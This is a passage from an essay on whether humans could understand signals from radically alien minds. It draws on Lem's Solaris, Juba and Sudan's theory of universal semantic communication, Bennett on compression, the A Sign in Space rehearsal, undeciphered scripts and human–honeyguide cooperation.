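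This is a real case of people building concepts for something that didn't fit the ones they had. However, Ørsted's needle moved the same way every time, whereas the ocean never repeats itself. An agent may also notice that someone is studying it and change its behaviour, or refuse to take part. Simons opens his paper with a remark by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that Aphrodite, if she exists, would not sit still for a test of reproducible effects. The astronomers are better off than Lem's solarists in one respect, because they can go over a recorded signal as often as they like.

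### Whether a story can show what is possible

Even if Lem meant his ocean to be incomprehensible, a novel may not be able to show that such a being is possible. A novelist could write a convincing story about a mathematician who finds a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass, even though Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists.

Van Inwagen makes this point with transparent iron. We can imagine a physicist who accepts a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holds up something that looks like a lump of glass, but imagining this ceremony doesn't tell us whether iron could be transparent. Lem describes ruined instruments, rival theories and a library full of failed research. All of these could result from studying an incomprehensible agent, but they could equally result from studying a complicated natural process that scientists had mistaken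 for one.

Lem does include some evidence that the ocean is more than a physical process like weather. It keeps its planet in an orbit that should be unstable, and it makes copies of people from the human visitors' memories. But these details persuade us because we understand them. An ocean that corrects an orbit is steering towards an outcome, and one that copies a dead woman from her husband's memories must contain a good deal of information about her. If Lem had left out all such details, we would have no more reason for calling the ocean an agent than Conant had for calling cows' moos an alien logic.

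A defender of Lem can fairly object that no story could meet van Inwagen's standard. An author who described an agent in enough detail to show that it was possible would have to understand how it worked, so it wouldn't be incomprehensible. Nagel's Martians also show that we can have reason to believe in something without being able to describe it. But Nagel's argument starts from human experience, which we know exists, whereas Lem's ocean exists only in the novel.

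*Solaris* is more useful against the claim that a powerful mind would obviously try to talk to us. It draws attention to the assumption that anything able to steer a planet would want to answer. Readers can then ask what supports that assumption and notice that they had no argument for it, even if they don't know whether the story's ocean is possible.

The astronomers would also need more than metaphysical possibility, the kind philosophers usually have in mind. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the laws of nature do not restrict metaphysical possibility. But anything that sends us a radio signal has to obey those laws. Even if an ocean that adjusts its own orbit is metaphysically possible, it might be physically impossible, and we can't find out by reading *Solaris*.

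## Whether common structure is enough to start a conversation

Suppose that the first three steps succeed. The sender of the pulses is an agent, it represents the effects of its actions, and it knows arithmetic as well as we do. According to step 4, the sender and the astronomers can therefore come to understand each other. But a traveller and a ticket clerk with no common language share much more than that, and the traveller may still take the wrong train because they misunderstood each other.

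The most precise work on this step comes from computer science. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication i*, ask whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. In an earlier draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they imagine an alien, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, by radio. They conclude that Bob can succeed if he can check whether he has got what he wants from Alice, although he may need an enormous amount of time.

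### Users, servers and sensing

Engineers usually follow Claude Shannon, whose 1948 theory of communication ignores meaning and assumes that both parties have already agreed on a code. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan drop that assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011) and identify the meaning of a message with what it achieves. They find the same idea in Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling out "slab!" and an assistant bringing one.

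In their theory, a user is a party trying to achieve something, and a server is a party that might help. The user doesn't know which of many possible servers it is dealing with, so it doesn't know what language to use. A goal consists of an environment and a test of whether events in that environment count as success. When a computer is connected to an unfamiliar printer, for example, the computer is the user, the printer is the server, and success means that the right page comes out.

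Sensing is the user's ability to tell whether it is making progress. It has to be safe, meaning that a failing user eventually gets a warning, so it can't be like a smoke alarm with no battery. It also has to be viable, meaning that with some server the warnings eventually stop, so it can't be like an alarm that never stops ringing.

### Trying every protocol

A protocol is a set of rules for what to send and how to respond to what comes back. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a user with good sensing can follow a universal strategy that works with every server in a large class. The user lists all the protocols, follows the first until it senses failure, moves on to the second, and so on. If protocol number 1,000 would work, the user either settles on an earlier one that also works or reaches number 1,000 and stays there. It can't stay forever with a failing protocol, because safe sensing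 will expose the failure.

This strategy works only if at least one protocol on the list works with the server, whatever the user has already said. An alien who ended contact forever after one wrong word would not meet this condition. The user must also be able to reach the goal after some early failures, so the strategy can't help someone who needs the right antidote on the first attempt.

Even if both parties have goals, those goals must also be compatible for them to start a conversation. The general thesis of Juba and Sudan's *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009) is that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are "verifiable and compatible". Minsky's argument also relied on cooperation.

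Even a successful conversation can contain misunderstandings. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice, talking with Bob, thinks "left" means right and "clockwise" means anticlockwise, and has swapped every related pair of words. Juba and Sudan count the conversation as a success because it would make sense to both parties. Alice and Bob could discover the swap if they both did an experiment that Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported in 1957 and compared their results. Wu's team found that spinning cobalt nuclei emit more electrons from one pole than from the other, which distinguishes the experiment from its mirror image.

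### Answers that the user can check

Sometimes the user can sense progress from the server's answers alone. Suppose we ask a visitor for a factor of 8,051, and it replies with seven flashes: long, short, long, short, short, long, long. If the reply is a binary number, we can read it in four obvious ways.

| Reading | Number | 8,051 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| long is 1, read forwards | 1010011 = 83 | 97 exactly |
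| short is 1, read forwards | 0101100 = 44 | not a whole number |
| long is 1, read backwards | 1100101 = 101 | not a whole number |
| short is 1, read backwards | 0011010 = 26 | not a whole number |

Only the first reading gives a factor, so it is probably right. A few more questions like this would leave little doubt. We would also have to find a way to ask the question, but we could search for that at the same time. A thousand ways of asking and four ways of reading the reply would give us 4,000 combinations to try.

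Juba and Sudan show how far this method can go with yes-or-no problems that Bob can't solve by himself. Their result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. One example is working out which player can force a win on a Hex board of any size. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem in this class, but nobody has proved it.

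Juba and Sudan prove that Bob can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE with the help of any sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice, even if he doesn't know her language. Their proof relies on Adi Shamir's result, from around 1990, that a very powerful computer can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a much weaker one. The weaker computer asks a series of partly random questions, and a false proof will almost certainly fail. Bob guesses how to interpret Alice, asks her such questions based on that guess, and checks whether her answers amount to a proof. If they don't, he tries another interpretation.

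They also prove that Bob can't do this for problems outside PSPACE if Alice might speak any of a wide enough range of languages. For every method he could use, there is an Alice who would help somebody else but leads Bob to a wrong answer. She misleads him on every question short enough for him to ask, and answers correctly only those that begin with a longer row of zeros than he ever sends. He can't catch her because he can't check her answers. So however clever Alice is, what Bob can learn from her this way depends on what he can verify.

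Juba and Sudan do not claim that Bob has learned Alice's language. After our exchange about 8,051, we know how the visitor writes numbers when it answers this kind of question. It might have many thoughts that match none of ours, and the exchange would have gone just as well.

### The cost of finding the right protocol

The main weakness of the universal strategy is how long it can take. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password of *k* binary digits. Every wrong guess gets the same silence, so the user can't tell which guesses were close and may need up to 2*ᵏ* attempts. A 20-digit password has about a million possibilities. With 60 digits, a user making a billion guesses per second could need 37 years.

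Goldreich and colleagues prove that whatever strategy the user follows, some *k*-digit password will lead to at least 2^((*k*−3)/2) errors. This minimum doubles with every two extra digits.

Distance doesn't make a password much harder to guess. The astronomers could send all the million possible 20-digit binary passwords in 12 days, at one per second, and then wait a thousand years to find out whether any had worked. But in a conversation where each question depends on the last answer, a hundred questions would take a hundred thousand years.

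A language that someone wants us to learn shouldn't be much like a password. If we correctly guess one word, that usually helps with others. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, explain when the search can be quick. The user has beliefs about which protocols a typical server will accept, and the server has beliefs about which protocols users will try. If *P* and *Q* are these two sets of probabilities, their agreement is

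α = Σ min(P(i), Q(i)),

where the sum covers every protocol *i*. For example, suppose the user gives three protocols probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the server gives the same three 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then α is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.4. Juba and Sudan prove that the time the user needs grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*/α, where *T* is the average time that the server takes to help the users it expects. An agreement of 0.4 is therefore plenty, even though each party's favourite protocol was the other's least favourite.

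Common structure could help with step 4 by improving the astronomers' first guesses, though it can't reveal what a signal means. If Minsky is right that different minds find the same few simple ideas, two civilisations might both try counting with pulses early on. But they need to agree about which protocols are natural, and having the same concepts doesn't ensure that. Juba and Sudan see no consensus even among humans about what makes a language natural. They suggest that users divide their probability between rival proposals, which slows the search only slightly if one of the proposals is good.

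### Messages that nobody can answer

The sender of the pulses cannot answer questions within the astronomers' lifetimes. Goldreich and colleagues report that any universal strategy for achieving a goal in a single finite session requires sensing, which is the user's ability to tell whether the goal has been achieved. A one-way message gives the receiver nothing to check a guess against, and therefore no general method for finding out what the sender wants.

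The receiver can still check some guesses about what the message describes. If a passage seems to predict an eclipse, the astronomers can look at the sky, and if it seems to contain sums, they can check the arithmetic. Lincos relies on this kind of check, but Juba and Sudan complain that Freudenthal never worked out how many examples would make a meaning obvious.

Suppose every example of RIK has the same number on both sides, as in "four RIK four". The word could mean "equals", but it could also mean "is at most", since four is at most four. Using the numbers from 1 to 10, 55 pairs fit "is at most", and only 10 of these have the same number twice. If RIK meant "is at most" and the sender picked five examples at random from these pairs, the chance that all five would have matching numbers is (10/55)⁵, or about one in 5,000, so five matching examples would be good evidence for "equals". But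 a sender that always began with the simplest cases could produce the same five examples for "is at most".

Juba and Sudan also suggest a one-way message that could show intelligence. The sender describes a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, then sends a result, and finally sends the number it started with. In a simple version, it sends a huge product of two prime numbers, followed later by the primes. The receiver would struggle to factor the product but could check the solution at once. The message would be evidence that the sender could set a puzzle and explain the answer, but the receiver wouldn't learn why the sender had set it.

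The sender has a different problem, because it can't sense whether anybody has understood. Goldreich and colleagues show that a user can sometimes succeed without any feedback, if wrong messages do no harm. A swimmer in trouble could shout "help" in every language he knows, and only one of them has to work. Similarly, a civilisation could broadcast the same lesson in a hundred formats and succeed without ever finding out. This would be a bad idea if the message in one format could be read as something harmful in another, as it would be if the swimmer's word for "help" invited people into the water in another language.

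A message could also provide its own feedback. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, discusses interstellar messages that consist of computer programs instead of fixed content. A receiver who could run such a program might ask it questions and get answers in seconds, even if the senders had died out. But the receiver would first have to work out how to run it. A receiver who built the wrong kind of machine might still get orderly results, and would have no one to point out the mistake.

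### Similar compulsions and experiences

Computers and printers can work together to print a page despite having no experiences in common. Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, takes a very different view of what communication requires. He is mainly interested in artificial intelligence, but he begins by asking why we might fail to recognise signals from aliens who were neither contacting us nor hiding from us.

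According to Bennett, we work out what people mean by asking what they are trying to do. We assume that they see the world roughly as we do, and look for an aim that would explain their behaviour. If someone at dinner points at the salt, we can guess what they want because we like salt on our own food. He describes an organism's whole life as a task, which depends on its surroundings, its body and its compulsions, such as hunger and pain. It learns its solution to that task from experience. He argues that two agents can communicate only if their solutions are roughly the same, which requires similar experiences that matter to them in similar ways.

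An alien with a different task might attach a different meaning to a signal, or notice a signal that means nothing to us. Bennett thinks the second case is especially troubling because our own solution determines what we pay attention to, so we might not see that there was anything to interpret.

This is a plausible account of how people usually understand each other, though Bennett supports it with an argument and no experimental data. Nor does it follow that there is no other way. We needed no shared compulsion to work out which flashes stood for 83, because we could check by multiplying. Bennett could fairly reply that this is only an exchange of factors and that we still have no idea why the visitor was willing to help. That suggests the two theories are partly about different things, since Goldreich and colleagues explain how we could get something from a stranger, and Bennett explains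 what it would take to know what the stranger meant.

Bennett's second argument concerns compression. A row of a thousand alternating ones and zeros has a very short description, so a sender can save energy by transmitting the description instead. A message in its shortest possible form has no pattern left, so it looks like random noise to anyone who lacks the decoder. An advanced civilisation that compressed its messages well might therefore be broadcasting all around us without our noticing.

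One of the papers Bennett cites for this claim, Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan's *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016), gives a reason to doubt it. The paper describes statistical tests that can reveal non-random structure in strings compressed by ordinary methods. This is compatible with Bennett's claim, which is about perfect compression. But no general procedure can find the shortest form of every message, so real senders may leave traces. A message sent through interstellar noise also needs some repetition so that receivers can correct errors. Astronomers would also be suspicious of apparent noise that arrived in a narrow band of frequencies from a single star, whatever its content.

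Bennett concludes that the more intelligent party must use terms the other can understand. The sender of our pulses seems to have done so, since groups of four, two and six pulses are almost entirely uncompressed.

### Codes that change as they go

Even a patient receiver might fail if each message changed the rules for interpreting later ones. The University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, an article by a doctoral student, describes this as self-modifying communication. The student imagines creatures that repeat a word, as in "I like like", to tell the listener to predict the rest of the sentence. Both parties then update a shared model, so the same repetition would lead to a different prediction next time, and outsiders might hear only noise.

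Humans already use simpler codes of this kind. LZW, a common compression method, starts with a short dictionary and adds to it as the message goes on. If the dictionary begins with 1 for A and 2 for B, the code for ABABABA is 1, 2, 3, 5. The number 3 stands for AB because the message started with AB. If the message had started with BA, 3 would have stood for BA.

An outsider can learn LZW because the dictionary always grows in the same way, although its entries differ from one message to the next. This probably applies more widely, since if the creatures understand each other, something must determine how each message changes the rules, and an outsider could try to discover it. This would be much harder if the changes depended on something that never appeared in the signal. The University of Oxford article mentions creatures with direct access to each other's internal states, perhaps through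 chemical signals. Someone with only a recording of their transmissions would be missing part of the code.

The article also gives reasons to doubt that such codes are common in messages between stars. A receiver of LZW who loses the first number will build the wrong dictionary and misread much of what follows, and other self-modifying codes would have the same weakness. In simulations, artificial agents that develop their own ways of communicating tend to settle on stable conventions. The student presents the idea as a coherent possibility and does not predict that aliens use it. A self-modifying code seems a particularly unlikely choice for a sender that wants strangers to understand.

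### A simulated message from Mars

In 2023 the artist Daniela de Paulis organised A Sign in Space, a rehearsal for receiving an alien message. On 24 May, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that she and a small team had prepared. Observatories in California, West Virginia and Italy picked it up about 16 minutes later and published their recordings. Several thousand people joined an online forum to try to decode the message.

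Participants took about ten days to extract the message from the radio signal, helped by the fact that the spacecraft used a human transmission format some of them already knew. The message was a picture, mostly black with clusters of white dots, and for a year nobody could interpret it. In June 2024 Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli solved this part of the puzzle by treating the picture as the starting position of a cellular automaton. When they ran the automaton long enough, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins.

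The European Space Agency announced the solution that October, but the meaning of the message remained open. The senders might be describing what they are made of, asking what we are made of, or even offering us a recipe. People who agree on which molecules the picture shows can still disagree about why someone would send it.

The project usefully demonstrates the gap between decoding and interpretation, but humans wrote the message. They and the Chaffins knew about cellular automata and how chemists draw molecules. This knowledge also made sensing possible, because the Chaffins could tell when to stop the automaton by recognising the diagrams. Someone who drew molecules differently might have run the automaton past the right step, seen more dots, and tried something else. The trial also did not test detection, since everyone knew when and where the message would arrive.

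### Scripts that nobody can read

Archaeologists have been trying to read some human messages for more than a century. The Cretan script Linear A survives in about 1,400 inscriptions with around 7,400 signs in total, which would fill about three typed pages. Many of its signs resemble those of Linear B, a later script that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952 and found to record Greek. Scholars can therefore reasonably guess how to pronounce much of Linear A, but they don't know what language it records.

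They do know a few of its words. On several tablets, *ku-ro* comes after a list of quantities and is followed by a number that is often their sum, so it almost certainly means "total". This is good evidence for the SETI researchers' plan to begin with mathematics, because scholars could use arithmetic to check their guess without help from the writers. But arithmetic has not been enough to decipher the rest of the language.

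Researchers even disagree about whether the signs of the Indus civilisation are writing. The signs appear on several thousand seals and other objects from what are now Pakistan and India, and the inscriptions average about five signs each. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs did not record a language. Many specialists disagree, but with texts this short, neither side has much evidence to test its theory against.

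The people who made these inscriptions had human brains, bodies and needs, so common structure is not enough to make a message readable. Successful decipherers have usually had something more. Jean-François Champollion had the Rosetta Stone, which gives the same decree in Egyptian and Greek, and Ventris had the advantage that scholars already knew Greek.

However, the scripts are an imperfect model of a radically alien mind. People wrote them, so we can guess that they recorded grain and gods, which makes the test too easy. But those people were writing for each other and had no reason to include lessons for strangers. This makes the test too hard, since a sender that wanted to teach us could supply thousands of pages of examples, starting with the simplest.

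### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

In Africa, people and a small bird called the greater honeyguide manage an exchange with no common language. The bird eats beeswax and is good at finding bees' nests but bad at getting into them, whereas people can use smoke and axes. A honeyguide chatters at a honey-hunter and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The hunter takes the honey and leaves wax for the bird.

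In northern Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg (2016) tested whether the birds understood this as an invitation. On 72 15-minute walks, they played recordings of the call, of human words, or of another animal. Compared with the other sounds, the honey-hunters' call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from 33 to about 66 per cent, and the chance of being shown a bees' nest from 16 to 54 per cent.

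Honeyguides probably learn to respond to the calls that local people use, rather than being born to respond to them. Spottiswoode and Brian Wood (2023) compared the Yao of Mozambique with the Hadza of Tanzania, who attract honeyguides by whistling. In Tanzania, honeyguides were over three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle as when they heard the Yao call. In Mozambique, they were nearly twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the Hadza whistle. The birds can't learn this from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

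Honeyguides and human hunters are a good example of what Goldreich and colleagues describe. The bird and the hunter want different things, but their goals are compatible, and each can easily tell whether it is making progress. The example is harder to reconcile with Bennett's claim that communication requires similar solutions to similar tasks, since a honeyguide and a human lead very different lives. Bennett could reply that both get hungry and look for bees' nests, and that such a limited exchange requires no more similarity than this.

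An alien might share much less with us than a honeyguide does. Birds and humans have a common ancestor, and they can see the same trees and hear the same calls. The honeyguide and the hunter also meet face to face, and they can soon find out whether they understood each other by looking in the tree. Even so, they have only ever communicated about bees, while Kukla's infants, who start with no shared topics, get much further within a few years.
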